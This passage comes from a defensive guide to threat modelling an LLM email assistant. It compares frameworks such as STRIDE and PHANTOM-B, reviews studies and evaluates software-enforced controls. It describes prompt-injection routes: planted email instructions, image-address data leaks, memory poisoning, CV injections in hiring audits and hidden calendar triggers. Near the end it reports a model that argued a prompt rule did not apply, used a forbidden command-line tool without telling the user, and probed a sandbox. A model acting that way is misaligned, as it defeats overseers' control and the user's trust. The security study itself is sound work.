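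- Between the scheduling agent and the software, because other people can write to that agent.
- Between the software and the company that hosts the model, where private mail leaves the developer's control.
- Between the model's reply and the display page.

Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), treats the page that displays an agent's output as a critical security boundary. This page is easy to overlook because it only shows text. Agents often write in Markdown, a simple formatting language that can include links and images. If the application displays this output without cleaning it first, the page may leak data or run an attacker's code.

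People do leave trust boundaries out of their diagrams. Shostack describes a student on one of his courses who used a language model to draw a diagram and called it "pretty good", although it had no trust boundaries.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses a diagram like this for a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. It maps known threats onto eight security boundaries and treats every flow across a boundary as a possible attack route. The developer can do the same with her seven.

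### What is worth protecting

Before looking for threats, she lists what an attacker could take, change or stop. She starts with the contents of the mailbox and the power to send mail in the user's name. The software also holds a credential for the mail server, which would let a thief read the mailbox without using the assistant. An attacker could damage the assistant's memory by adding a false entry. The assistant has to be available each morning, at a cost the company can afford.

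The accuracy of the summary also belongs on the list, because a user who trusts a false summary can miss a deadline or pay the wrong account. A developer thinking about theft may forget it because it can't be stolen.

A leak of the system prompt matters less if the prompt contains no secrets. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP advises developers to assume outsiders could discover the prompt.

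### Applying STRIDE

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999. The developer checks whether any of the six could happen at each element and flow in her diagram.

- Spoofing means pretending to be somebody else. A stranger puts the manager's name in the "From" field, and the assistant acts on the email because its system prompt tells it to act on the manager's requests.
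- Tampering means changing data without permission. An email gets the assistant to overwrite its saved note of a supplier's bank details.
- Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove who was responsible. The user says she never asked for a message that went out in her name, and the logs don't show whether she or an email prompted it.
- Information disclosure means revealing data to someone who shouldn't have it. A planted instruction makes the assistant put a confidential figure into the web address of an image in the summary. The display page requests the image from the attacker's server, and the figure goes with the request.
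- Denial of service means making a system unavailable. Someone sends thousands of long emails overnight, and the assistant spends its whole daily budget before the user wakes up.
- Elevation of privilege means gaining powers that one isn't supposed to have. A stranger who can only write to the user gets the assistant to write to other people as the user.

STRIDE sorts threats by their effect, so it has no separate category for prompt injection, even though a planted instruction could cause most of the problems above. Removing images from the summary closes one leak, but the same instruction might still leak data through the email tool.

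*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* applies STRIDE to a data flow diagram of a system with LLM components. It argues for analysing the whole system together because attackers can combine ordinary methods, such as eavesdropping, with attacks on the model.

*Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE*, from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, argues that STRIDE breaks down for agents because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. The same agent may also be a trusted insider to one process and a potentially hostile outsider to another. Shostack, by contrast, says ordinary data flow diagrams can represent LLMs without extension.

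Shostack seems right about the inbox assistant, because drawing the model, the memory and the software separately removes most of the confusion. The scheduling agent is harder to diagram because the developer can't see inside it, but she can still draw it as an external entity and trust it no more than the least trustworthy person who can write to it.

A more serious gap for her purposes is that STRIDE was designed to model attacks. If the assistant tells the user that Thursday's meeting is on Tuesday, the user misses the meeting, but no attacker was involved and none of STRIDE's six categories fits the failure well.

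### Adding PHANTOM-B

Shostack published PHANTOM-B in July 2026 for teams that call a language model, whether they run it themselves or rent it. The name combines the initials of eight threats. The questions in the table apply each threat to the inbox assistant.

| Threat | What it covers | A question about the inbox assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Input that changes what the model does | Which parts of the model's input can a stranger write? |
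| Hallucination | Output at odds with facts, arithmetic or common sense | What happens if the summary invents a deadline? |
| Anthropomorphization | Expecting the model to behave like a person | Are we counting on it to be discreet because we told it the mail is private? |
| Non-explainability | Output that nobody can account for | If it leaves out a message, can we find out why? |
| Training issues | Bad training data, accidental or planted | What do we know about the model we chose? |
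| Over-reliance | Accepting output because checking it takes effort | Does anyone read a confirmation before it goes out? |
| Missing security engineering | Ordinary security work that nobody did | Who can read the logs, and do they contain whole emails? |
| Biases | Skewed judgements inherited from training | Does it rank a message lower if the sender's English is poor? |

Anthropomorphization is an unusual entry because the developer makes the mistake. Shostack's example is the belief that adding "Do not do X" to a prompt makes X less likely, as it would with a person. He wonders whether mentioning X might make it more likely, but offers no evidence. On non-explainability, he warns that asking the model for its reasons won't help, because it will produce a plausible answer whether or not the answer is accurate.

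A developer who rents a model can't change its training data, but she can consider it when choosing a model. Shostack cites research from October 2025 in which roughly 250 planted documents were enough to poison models across a wide range of sizes.

He intends the eight threats as prompts for thinking, and warns that people may struggle to sort specific findings into them. Suppose an email tells the assistant to remember new bank details for a supplier, and a month later the user asks for the details and pays. This could count as prompt injection, as over-reliance, or as missing security engineering because nothing checks what goes into the memory. A team that had to file it under one heading could spend half a meeting choosing. With PHANTOM-B, the team only has to write the threat down, and loses about a minute if two prompts lead to the same threat. But it can't show that its analysis was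 complete by pointing to an entry under each heading.

PHANTOM-B covers only the model and the software that calls it, while STRIDE covers the whole system. Shostack compares PHANTOM-B to a fixed-length camera lens, which does one job well. Its "Missing security engineering" entry is a reminder to do all the other security work, and a team that used PHANTOM-B alone would have to rely on that one entry to find threats to the rest of the system. A team would find a stolen mail credential more easily with STRIDE and an invented deadline more easily with PHANTOM-B.

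Shostack says in *Why PHANTOM-B?* that a team can apply PHANTOM-B to any LLM deployment in under an hour. Even if that is right, studies of the method would still be needed to show how many of the important threats the team will find.

### The inbox threat table

Using both lists on her diagram, the developer might record the following.

| Route | Attacker | Harm | Part affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
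| Text of an email | Anyone with the address | The assistant forwards private mail to an outsider | Tool that sends mail |
| Hidden text in an invoice | Fraudster | The summary tells the user to pay a different account | Summary |
| Email that the assistant saves as a note | Fraudster | False bank details come up weeks later | Memory |
| Email that appears to come from the manager | Impostor | The assistant acts on an instruction the manager never gave | Rule about the manager in the system prompt |
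| Image address in the summary | Anyone with the address | The display page sends private text to the attacker's server | Display page |
| Request from the scheduling agent | Anyone who can send that agent an invitation | The assistant reveals who the user is meeting and why | Connection between the agents |
| Email that looks like hacking | Anyone with the address | An older model answers and obeys a planted instruction | Model service |
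| Thousands of long emails | Someone who wants to disrupt the company | The budget runs out and no summary arrives | Software and model account |
| Copies of emails in the logs | Employee or intruder who can read the logs | Someone reads the mail without going near the assistant | Logs |
| Two contacts called Mike | Nobody | A confirmation with private details goes to the wrong Mike | Choice of recipient |

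The last row adapts an example from Google, which uses the term "rogue actions" for both accidents like this and actions that an attacker causes. It is the only row whose failure might appear in ordinary use of the chat box, and only if her test account includes two people named Mike.

A tester at a chat box asks how the assistant will reply to an input, but most of these rows came from questions about the surrounding system: who can write to the memory, which model answers when a classifier blocks a request, whether the display page loads images from other sites, and who can open the logs. The tester can answer several of these questions by reading code or settings, without prompting the model.

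Some harms also appear too late for an ordinary test to catch. Google describes a rule hidden in a calendar invitation that opens the user's front door whenever the user later says an unrelated keyword. A tester who planted the invitation but never said the keyword would see nothing happen and could miss the attack.

The table depends on the application's design. Moia and colleagues examine how a system's threats vary with design choices, including where prompts come from, which resources the model can reach and whether users share infrastructure. Removing the assistant's memory would eliminate one row. If the developer sells the assistant to many companies and keeps their mail in one database, she has to add a row for the risk that one customer's mail appears in another customer's summary.

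### Who is allowed to ask

The table lists forwarding an email as a harm, but the assistant is supposed to forward email when the user asks. An attacker's request can match the user's word for word, so neither the model nor a filter can distinguish them from the text alone.

In an LLM-based hiring system, a request to waive a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate is an attack on the screening rules if it comes from an ordinary recruiter, but a valid exception if it comes from an authorised administrator. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) measured this problem in an audit of such systems.

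Researchers tested four open-weight models on 56 synthetic CVs covering 14 jobs. In one experiment, a user without permission asked the model to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. When the prompt included the hiring rule but didn't specify who could change it, the models complied 65% of the time. Forbidding everyone from changing the rule cut that to 6%. Compliance was also 6% when the prompt specified which users could make exceptions and the application supplied the user's identity separately from the message. When the researchers also marked the user's text as separate from the instructions, compliance fell to about 1%.

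The ban does as well as the permissions on the 6% figure, but it is also meant to refuse the administrator, so a company that uses it loses its legitimate exceptions. With permissions and marking together, three of the four models carried out every authorised request. Roy and colleagues measure both blocked attacks and completed authorised requests, because counting only blocked attacks would miss this difference.

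Candidates could also hide instructions in their CVs. The best protections cut compliance with these instructions from about 96% to below 6%, but results varied by model. A simple warning to treat the CV as content stopped every attempt on GPT-OSS-120B, while Nemotron-3-Ultra still complied when the researchers combined a warning with marked text.

These percentages measure how well a model can follow permissions explained to it. They are much weaker evidence of security, because the attacks did not adapt to the defence. The marking technique was a form of spotlighting, which Nasr and colleagues defeated with an adaptive search. Roy and colleagues say that the application must establish who the user is and enforce permissions for consequential actions.

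The models' explanations were a poor record of what had happened. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed the decision, it also introduced a problem in the stated justification. In one example, the model began to report that a candidate met a requirement the candidate had failed. Such problems appeared in only eight of the 2,098 cases where the decision held. A reviewer who read only the explanation could therefore see a false reason for a decision an attacker had caused. To address the repudiation threat, the developer needs the software to record which emails the model read and which tool calls followed, rather than relying on the model's explanation.

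She can add authority to her diagram by writing next to each incoming arrow what the senders may ask for. The user may ask for any message to be forwarded. The manager may ask for a meeting time if the mail system has verified the manager's address, but may not ask for the contents of the mailbox. Everyone else may supply information but may not request anything.

This rule is harder to apply when the user asks the assistant to confirm Thursday's meeting "with whoever proposed it", because the recipient's address has to come from an email. The sender has no authority to make the assistant write to anyone, but the user has allowed the assistant to take the recipient of one particular message from that email. The developer would have to decide what this permission covers, for example whether the confirmation may include anything besides the time and place. She is unlikely to face that decision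 while checking that summaries look right.

### Other frameworks

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose current edition came out in August 2026, ranks risks across the industry. According to SC Media, the first three are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The next three are supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, and unbounded consumption, meaning unlimited use that can run up costs or take the service down. The last four are misinformation, exposure of hidden context such as system prompts, weaknesses in the embeddings (numerical representations of text) that applications use to search by meaning, and careless handling of the model's output. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion.

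According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true of mature teams, but Dai and colleagues found visible tests for this kind of attack in very few open-source agent projects. Victims may also seldom notice or report these attacks. Prompt injection's first place on the list is therefore mostly an expert judgement.

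The developer can't learn from an industry ranking which risks her own system has, a criticism Shostack makes of vulnerability lists in general. The ranking is more useful to her as a final check. Going down the list, she might notice that her table has no row for supply chain risks, such as an update that changes a third-party tool's description.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced OWASP's separate list for agents in December 2025. The list covers goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chains, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. It fits the inbox assistant better than the general list does. She can probably cross off unexpected code execution, because her assistant has no tool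 that runs code.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, publishes ATLAS, a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with countermeasures and case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases and a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. It also describes scripts for rehearsing attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. ATLAS suits a security team that wants to imitate real attackers in detail, but it is more than one developer needs for a first analysis.

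Google's SAIF starts from the architecture. Google says its risk map divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, then shows where 15 risks occur and which controls apply to each. The extension for agents adds parts such as memory, tools and the display of replies. Google's page for agents lists user approval, limited permissions and logging, so Shostack is mistaken when he writes that SAIF leaves out defences, as PHANTOM-B does.

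MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is meant for systems in which several agents interact. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. IriusRisk's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling* describes seven layers, from the underlying model and its data up to the wider ecosystem of agents, and says MAESTRO covers problems that STRIDE misses, such as agents colluding. Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO* presents it as a way to find threats within and between layers, to be used alongside OWASP's agent threats. The developer has one agent and a connection to another, so she could reasonably wait to use MAESTRO until there are more agents.

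Nagaraja and Bahsi published a framework in March 2026 for deciding which threats to treat first. They start with an attacker's possible goal and draw a tree of the steps that lead to it. For the inbox assistant, the goal might be to leak private mail. A planted instruction first has to reach the model through an email, an attachment or the memory. The model then has to produce a tool call, and the software has to send the message. However the instruction arrives, the attack has to pass through that last step. In their healthcare example, many threats likewise shared a few steps, where one defence could interrupt several attacks.

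They score each step with the exploitability part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate software flaws. Version 3.1 multiplies four factors and a constant:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

A planted email arrives over a network (0.85), is simple to send (0.77), needs no account (0.85) and works only after the user asks for a summary (0.62). Its CVSS exploitability score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.8 out of a possible 3.9. None of these factors directly measures how often the model follows the email's instructions. A model that follows them half the time gets the same score as one that follows them one time in a thousand, unless the scorer changes the complexity to "high", which lowers the score to 1.6. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite earlier research that found too little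 variation in CVSS scores for individual LLM attacks. They argue that scoring whole attack paths gives more meaningful differences, since a path also includes ordinary steps such as stealing a login.

Shostack's PHANTOM-B paper compares several of these tools. The table combines their main uses with his ratings of the effort they take.

| Framework | Main use | Effort to learn | Effort to use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
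| PHANTOM-B | Finding threats in the LLM parts of one system | Low | Low |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | Checking for common risks | Low | Medium |
| OWASP Top 10 for agents | Checking for risks specific to agents | Not rated | Not rated |
| MITRE ATLAS | Studying and imitating attackers' techniques | High | High |
| Google SAIF | Matching risks and controls to parts of a system | Medium | Low |
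| MAESTRO | Analysing systems of several agents | Very high | High |
| Nagaraja and Bahsi's framework | Comparing attack paths and defences | Not rated | Not rated |

Shostack is rating his own tool against its competitors, and he also sells training in threat modelling. However, he marks PHANTOM-B "low" for detail and gives "high" to OWASP's LLM list, ATLAS and SAIF. The ratings predate the 2026 edition of the OWASP list. His rating of MAESTRO deserves the least weight, because he marks it "not evaluated" on three of the five measures and says it is very hard to learn because it doesn't follow his own four questions.

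## What studies show about how well threat modelling works

The developer can't tell from her ten-row threat table how many threats are missing, and she doesn't know whether the afternoon she spent on it made the assistant safer than another afternoon of trying inputs would have. Researchers have measured how many threats people miss in ordinary software, mostly with students, but they have barely studied how threat modelling compares with manual testing.

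### How many threats people find

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how well 57 master's students, working in 14 teams, applied STRIDE. The teams came from three successive years of a university course. Each team drew a data flow diagram of an online publishing system for newspapers, checked each part of the diagram against a catalogue of known threats, and wrote up the ones that applied. They had three lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home.

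Security experts then marked the reports. They counted a threat as correct if it matched a catalogue entry, applied to this system and was realistic. They counted a threat as missed if it was an applicable catalogue entry that the team had left out. The system had no security controls in the first two years. In the third, the teams added controls on who could log in and what they could do, and their diagrams grew from about 14 elements to 47.

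| Average per team | First two years (10 teams) | Third year (4 teams) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of work | 25 | 74 |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Share of applicable threats missed | 64% | 69% |

The hourly rates leave out the time spent writing threats up. With that included, the rate for the first two years falls to 0.9.

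Teams varied widely in how many threats they found. In the first two years, one team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats.

Most students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty. The researchers got the impression from a questionnaire and the final exams that students didn't realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them. With ten teams, that is only a hint, but a developer who fills in her table quickly shouldn't take her speed as a sign that it is complete.

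If she had missed the same share of threats as the students did in the first two years, her ten-row table would be missing about 18. That figure is only illustrative, because the students analysed a different system and their catalogue divided threats very finely, with up to 20 entries for denial of service alone.

### Whether the technique matters

Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, compared applying STRIDE to each element of a diagram with applying it to each interaction between elements. They found no significant difference in the share of correct threats or the number found per hour, but couldn't show that the variants were equivalent. They say practitioners have little evidence for choosing a technique.

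*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared two teams of automotive experts. One used STRIDE and documented 27 threats. The other used a variant that concentrates on the biggest risks and documented 13. But the researchers judged 15 of the STRIDE team's threats too vague to assess. For example, the team agreed that a phone could be hacked but didn't discuss how. That left the STRIDE team with 12 correct threats, compared with 13 for the other team. Each row of the developer's table has to name a route, an attacker and a harm, which guards against this kind of vagueness.

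### New York City's cyber command

Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) note in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* that few studies analyse how threat modelling works in practice. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues did so in *The Battle for New York*, for which they introduced threat modelling in 2017 to the organisation that defends New York City's government from cyber attacks.

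Twenty-five staff, 37% of the workforce, took part, and none had applied a threat modelling framework before. Each attended a one-hour class, then spent up to an hour applying Center of Gravity, a method from military planning, to their own job. A person using the method identifies the asset everything else depends on, works out what it needs to function, lists what could take those things away, and plans defences.

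The analysis took 37 minutes on average. The 25 plans contained 147 defensive measures, and participants said that 33% of these were new to the organisation and another 31% would improve existing defences. Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the plans would address the threats identified, but only 16 were detailed enough to implement immediately. Thirty days later, 20 participants said they regularly used the ideas in their work, and four of the other five said they were too busy.

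After 120 days, Stevens and colleagues measured the results of three of the new defences:

- Staff had installed monitoring software on 1,331 machines that nobody had been watching, and it detected 541 intrusion attempts.
- They had added a second login step to 80 accounts, which stopped attackers from taking over five privileged ones.
- They had invited outside researchers to look for flaws in a public web service for 24 hours, and the researchers found three.

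The study had no comparison group, so two hours of some other training might have produced the same measures. The staff had volunteered, so they may have been unusually interested. The number of intrusion attempts, 541, depends on how often attackers tried those machines, so another organisation can't expect a similar number.

The most persuasive detail is that the measures were ordinary. A second login step was already standard security advice, and the organisation complied with the standards that applied to it, but those accounts didn't have one. Threat modelling seems to have led people to notice the gap and act on it.

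People invited to attack the service found the three web flaws. A participant had recommended inviting them because automated scanners can miss complex problems. The threat model gave the organisation a reason to test, but it didn't identify those flaws.

### Threat models drafted by language models

None of these studies involved an LLM application. Nagaraja and Bahsi's healthcare threat model covers one, but they scored it without attacking a running system to check whether it predicted which attacks would work. Much of the other recent research is about whether a language model can do some of the threat modelling itself.

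*Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach* (Wäspi, 2025) describes a tool that takes a data flow diagram and picks relevant threats from an OWASP guide to AI security. A language model then explains how each threat applies to the system. Wäspi tried the tool on two invented systems, one that predicts patients' future health problems and one that detects anomalies at a bank. For comparison, a security expert, an AI specialist, a software engineer and an economist each chose four threats per system from a prepared list.

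With the best settings for each system, the tool listed five threats for the health system and seven for the bank. Both lists included all four threats that the interviewees had chosen most often. This is encouraging, but Wäspi selected the settings using the same two systems, so the tool might do worse on other systems.

Wäspi's headline "true positive rate" also needs careful interpretation, because it measures the share of the tool's suggestions that matched the interviewees' top four threats, not the share of those threats that it found. One setting scored 100% on the bank by naming a single threat and missed the other three.

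Other researchers have tested whether models can sort threats into STRIDE's categories. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best of five models reached 72% accuracy on threats to 5G mobile networks. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) found that larger models generally did better at the same kind of task, but not consistently or by enough for reliable threat modelling. The 2025 study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Sorting threats also matters less than finding them, because a misclassified threat is still recorded.

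Expert approval is weak evidence too. *Auspex* (2025) reports that eight experts mostly agreed that a tool's threat models were clear and its scenarios realistic. A clear threat model with realistic scenarios could still omit most of the threats.

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) compares Microsoft's threat modelling tool with one based on *ThreMoLIA* (2025), an approach designed for LLM applications. It uses two applications that programmers made vulnerable on purpose, and checks how many of the known flaws each threat model covers. Known flaws are a better standard than an expert's opinion because they are certainly there. But the test doesn't count threats that the programmers didn't know about.

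A person still has to decide which of the threats a model suggests are real. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a plan for an experiment on that decision, says that none of the earlier studies it reviewed had investigated how to help people make it. If the developer asks a model to draft her table, she will have less work to do finding threats but more judging them.

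### Comparing threat modelling with manual testing

No controlled study seems to have compared threat modelling with manual testing, either for LLM applications or for ordinary software. Such a study could give two groups of developers the same inbox assistant and the same number of hours. One group would test it by hand and the other would build a threat model. Both groups would then fix the problems they had found, and skilled attackers would try to break both versions.

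In a small before-and-after observation by Scandariato and colleagues, four teams of third-year students wrote security requirements for a publishing system before applying STRIDE and again afterwards. At first, every team neglected authentication (checking who a user is), although the instructions had asked for it. They assumed that some form of login existed. None of their access rules covered deleting information.

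Afterwards, the teams asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. They also considered how customers could tell that the site was genuine. STRIDE may have caused the improvement, but the teams had also spent many more hours on the system by then, and people usually do better on a second attempt.

Twelve of the 25 New York participants said the exercise had shown them needs or weaknesses they had never considered. Seven of the other 13 said it merely reorganised ideas they already used.

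A structured list can also expose gaps in published tests. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and Bray (2026) used STRIDE and 932 security studies to build a grid of attack targets and techniques, then checked which cells the public benchmarks cover. Three of the main benchmarks, including AgentDojo, which Nasr and colleagues used, together cover at most a quarter of the grid. No standard benchmark tests for disruption of service, although one published attack multiplied a model's token use by 46.

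Some cells matter much more than others, so this doesn't mean that benchmarks miss three quarters of the risk. But the developer's table includes emails that exhaust her budget, and she could pass all three benchmarks without learning anything about that threat.

These studies provide moderate evidence that threat modelling gets people to ask questions they would otherwise have missed, but much weaker evidence that it makes software harder to attack. None of them shows how the benefit compares with that of spending the same time on manual testing.

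### Objections and replies

A list can only contain threats that somebody already knew about. The scoring of the student reports had the same limitation, because a threat outside the catalogue couldn't count as correct. STRIDE partly avoids the problem because the effects it lists change more slowly than attackers' methods. A team using it in 2021 would have asked how an email assistant might leak mail, but would probably not have thought of an email containing instructions to the model. PHANTOM-B adds that threat, and will need further additions when attackers find new methods.

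The result also depends on who does the threat modelling. Wäspi's four interviewees worked from the same list and diagrams, yet together they chose nine different threats for the health system, and all four agreed on only one. For the bank, they chose eight and didn't all agree on any. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe a related problem in companies, where security, software and machine-learning teams often lack a shared understanding of threats.

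In New York, 16 of 18 technicians named a technical tool as the asset everything else depended on, while four of six support staff named something like funding or working relationships. A group with both would have considered a wider range of failures, which is a good reason to invite more people to threat modelling sessions. A single developer testing manually considers an even narrower range than a group of people in the same role.

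The diagrams used in threat modelling go out of date. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) describes threat modelling and similar methods as labour-intensive, hard to scale and in need of frequent updates. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) cites a case study that found 21 challenges in using Microsoft's threat modelling approach at a company with five agile projects, which change their software in short cycles.

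Old test results become outdated in the same way, but a diagram at least helps the developer see which part has changed. Wäspi cites OWASP's advice to create a threat model after events such as a new feature, a security incident or a change in architecture. A developer who followed that advice could still miss some changes, because the company that hosts the developer's model could change which model answers a blocked request without any change to the developer's own code.

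The most serious objection is that a finished document can give people false confidence. The students were probably overconfident about reports that had missed about two thirds of the threats. A numerical score can make this worse. In their healthcare example, Nagaraja and Bahsi give prompt injection an exploitability score of 3.89, which drops to 2.22 once some light protections, including delimiters, are added.

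The score is lower because they assumed that these protections make an attack more complex. They didn't test this assumption, and they present the scores mainly as a way to rank and compare risks. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues almost always defeated markers of this kind. If the developer adds delimiters and lowers the score in her own table, the new score reflects only what she expects them to do. She has to attack the assistant to find out how often an email still gets past them.

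## How to turn threats into design decisions

Adding delimiters is one answer to Shostack's third question, "What are we going to do about it?" The developer must answer that question for each of the ten rows in her threat table. She can remove the feature that makes the threat possible, reduce the risk with a control, transfer the risk to somebody else, or accept it.

In one threat, the assistant saves an email as a note and brings up the false bank details in it weeks later. The developer added memory to store preferences, such as summary length, which strangers should not be able to set. She can remove the assistant's ability to write to memory and give the user a settings page instead. This closes the route from email to memory whatever the model does, but is slightly less convenient for the user.

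The row about thousands of long emails needs less work. The assistant already has a daily budget, which caps the money lost. She could transfer part of the remaining risk by paying a mail-filtering company to deal with floods. After that, the worst case is that the user gets no summary one morning and has to read the inbox directly. The company can reasonably accept that risk, as long as someone with the authority to do so makes the decision and records it.

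None of this works for the email that makes the assistant forward private mail. Reading strangers' email is the assistant's job, so she can't remove that feature. Insurance might compensate the company after a leak, but it wouldn't make the mail private again. The people who wrote the leaked messages never agreed to accept the risk. She therefore has to reduce the risk, and the controls available to her differ greatly in strength.

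### Why a line in the system prompt is the weakest control

A new sentence in the system prompt is quick to write, but it is only more text in the same input as the attack. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that prompt wording and special training give some protection but no guarantees. TicketOracle's hardened prompt listed the permitted addresses, but a planted review still got past it on one model because the tool would fetch any address.

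A model can break a rule in its prompt even when nobody is attacking it. While monitoring internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic found a case where a near-final version couldn't open a web page with its approved tools. The system prompt prohibited using command-line tools in that situation and required the model to inform the user instead. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the rule and argued that it didn't apply. It then fetched the page with a command-line program and didn't tell the user.

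Attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. In another case, an earlier version of the model tried to search the web from inside a sandbox that cut off its access. The request failed because the sandbox didn't have the weakness the model was trying to exploit.

The developer should probably keep her line about forwarding mail anyway, since it takes almost no effort and may stop a crude attack. But she shouldn't mark any row of her table as dealt with because of it.

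### Controls that the software enforces

The surrounding software runs every tool call, so it can block one even if an attacker has manipulated the model. The simplest way to use this control is to limit what the model can call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving an agent no more access than its user has, then removing any access the task doesn't need. Their example is a standard command for finding files that can also execute code on the files it finds, so a tool that only searches is safer.

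The inbox assistant's sending tool also accepts any recipient and any text, though the user mostly wants to confirm meetings. The developer could replace it with a function that takes a meeting from the calendar and sends a fixed reply to its organiser. A planted instruction might still cause the model to confirm a meeting the user didn't want, but the model couldn't forward mail.

If she needs the general tool, the software can check the values in each call. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) describes a strict version. The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any tool result. Code then picks out the values that decide whom or what an action affects, such as recipients, amounts and web addresses. An action runs only if each of those values appears exactly in the user's request or the user confirms it. An email the model reads can't add an outgoing message or change the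 recipient of one, though it can still influence what the message says.

Xu and colleagues tried this defence on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 when the same models had no defence. But the defence also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the models completed when not under attack, from 59.4% to 28.1%. Most of the loss came from small models planning badly. Some came from requests like "confirm with whoever proposed it", where the address appears only in an email and the system has to ask the user. The test counted every such question as a failure, but a real user could answer it.

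Data can also leave in a web address that the agent opens, even though opening an address looks like reading. In a small test, 85 of 168 such attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with CapLite, which checks addresses even for read-only tools. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) makes a similar point about browser agents, where each tool moves data between zones of different trust. The developer can follow each outgoing arrow on her diagram and ask whether the product needs it. Her display page doesn't need images from other sites, so she can block them all.

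Blocking all destinations is safer than allowing a list of approved ones. In the EchoLeak attack, data left through a Microsoft address that the page's restrictions allowed. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, said in a talk that lists of approved commands also made some attacks easier, because the agent already had approval for the commands the attack needed (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

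Finally, the software can ask the user before it does anything irreversible, such as sending or deleting mail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this suits an email assistant fairly well, since the user has just asked for the action and expects to review it. Reviewing is harder on a voice interface than on a desktop screen. They also warn that tired people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in a draft as non-printing characters. The software should therefore ask only about actions that matter, strip out invisible characters, and show the real recipient and text instead of the model's description of them.

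A confirmation step protects only the actions the designer attaches it to. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* page reported a laboratory demonstration against Meta's Muse assistant. Researchers used a malicious web page to extract a user's private conversations without triggering any approval prompt.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that the attacker can write, and can communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The inbox assistant has all three, and an ordinary request for a summary brings them together.

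Meta's "Rule of Two", which Poireault also describes, turns this into a design test. An agent should have at most two of the three properties in any session unless a person approves its actions. The product needs both the private mail and the strangers' text, so the developer has to remove the third property, the ability to send data out. The assistant could write drafts for the user to send, the display page could load nothing from other sites, and the connection to the scheduling agent could carry only free and busy times. The user would then have to click to send each message.

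Fogel calls these ideas helpful heuristics and says some attacks work with only two of the properties. The developer's table already includes one such attack, the invoice with hidden text, which costs the company money without leaking anything.

### Design patterns for agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They propose building agents for narrower jobs instead. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, the design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns that do this to different degrees.

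| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the user loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Little, through outside content | Anything that requires reading, including summaries |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the text of an email | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads |
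| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document | Tasks that don't divide this way |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Distort the text that the second model produces | Some tasks that are hard to plan without seeing the data |
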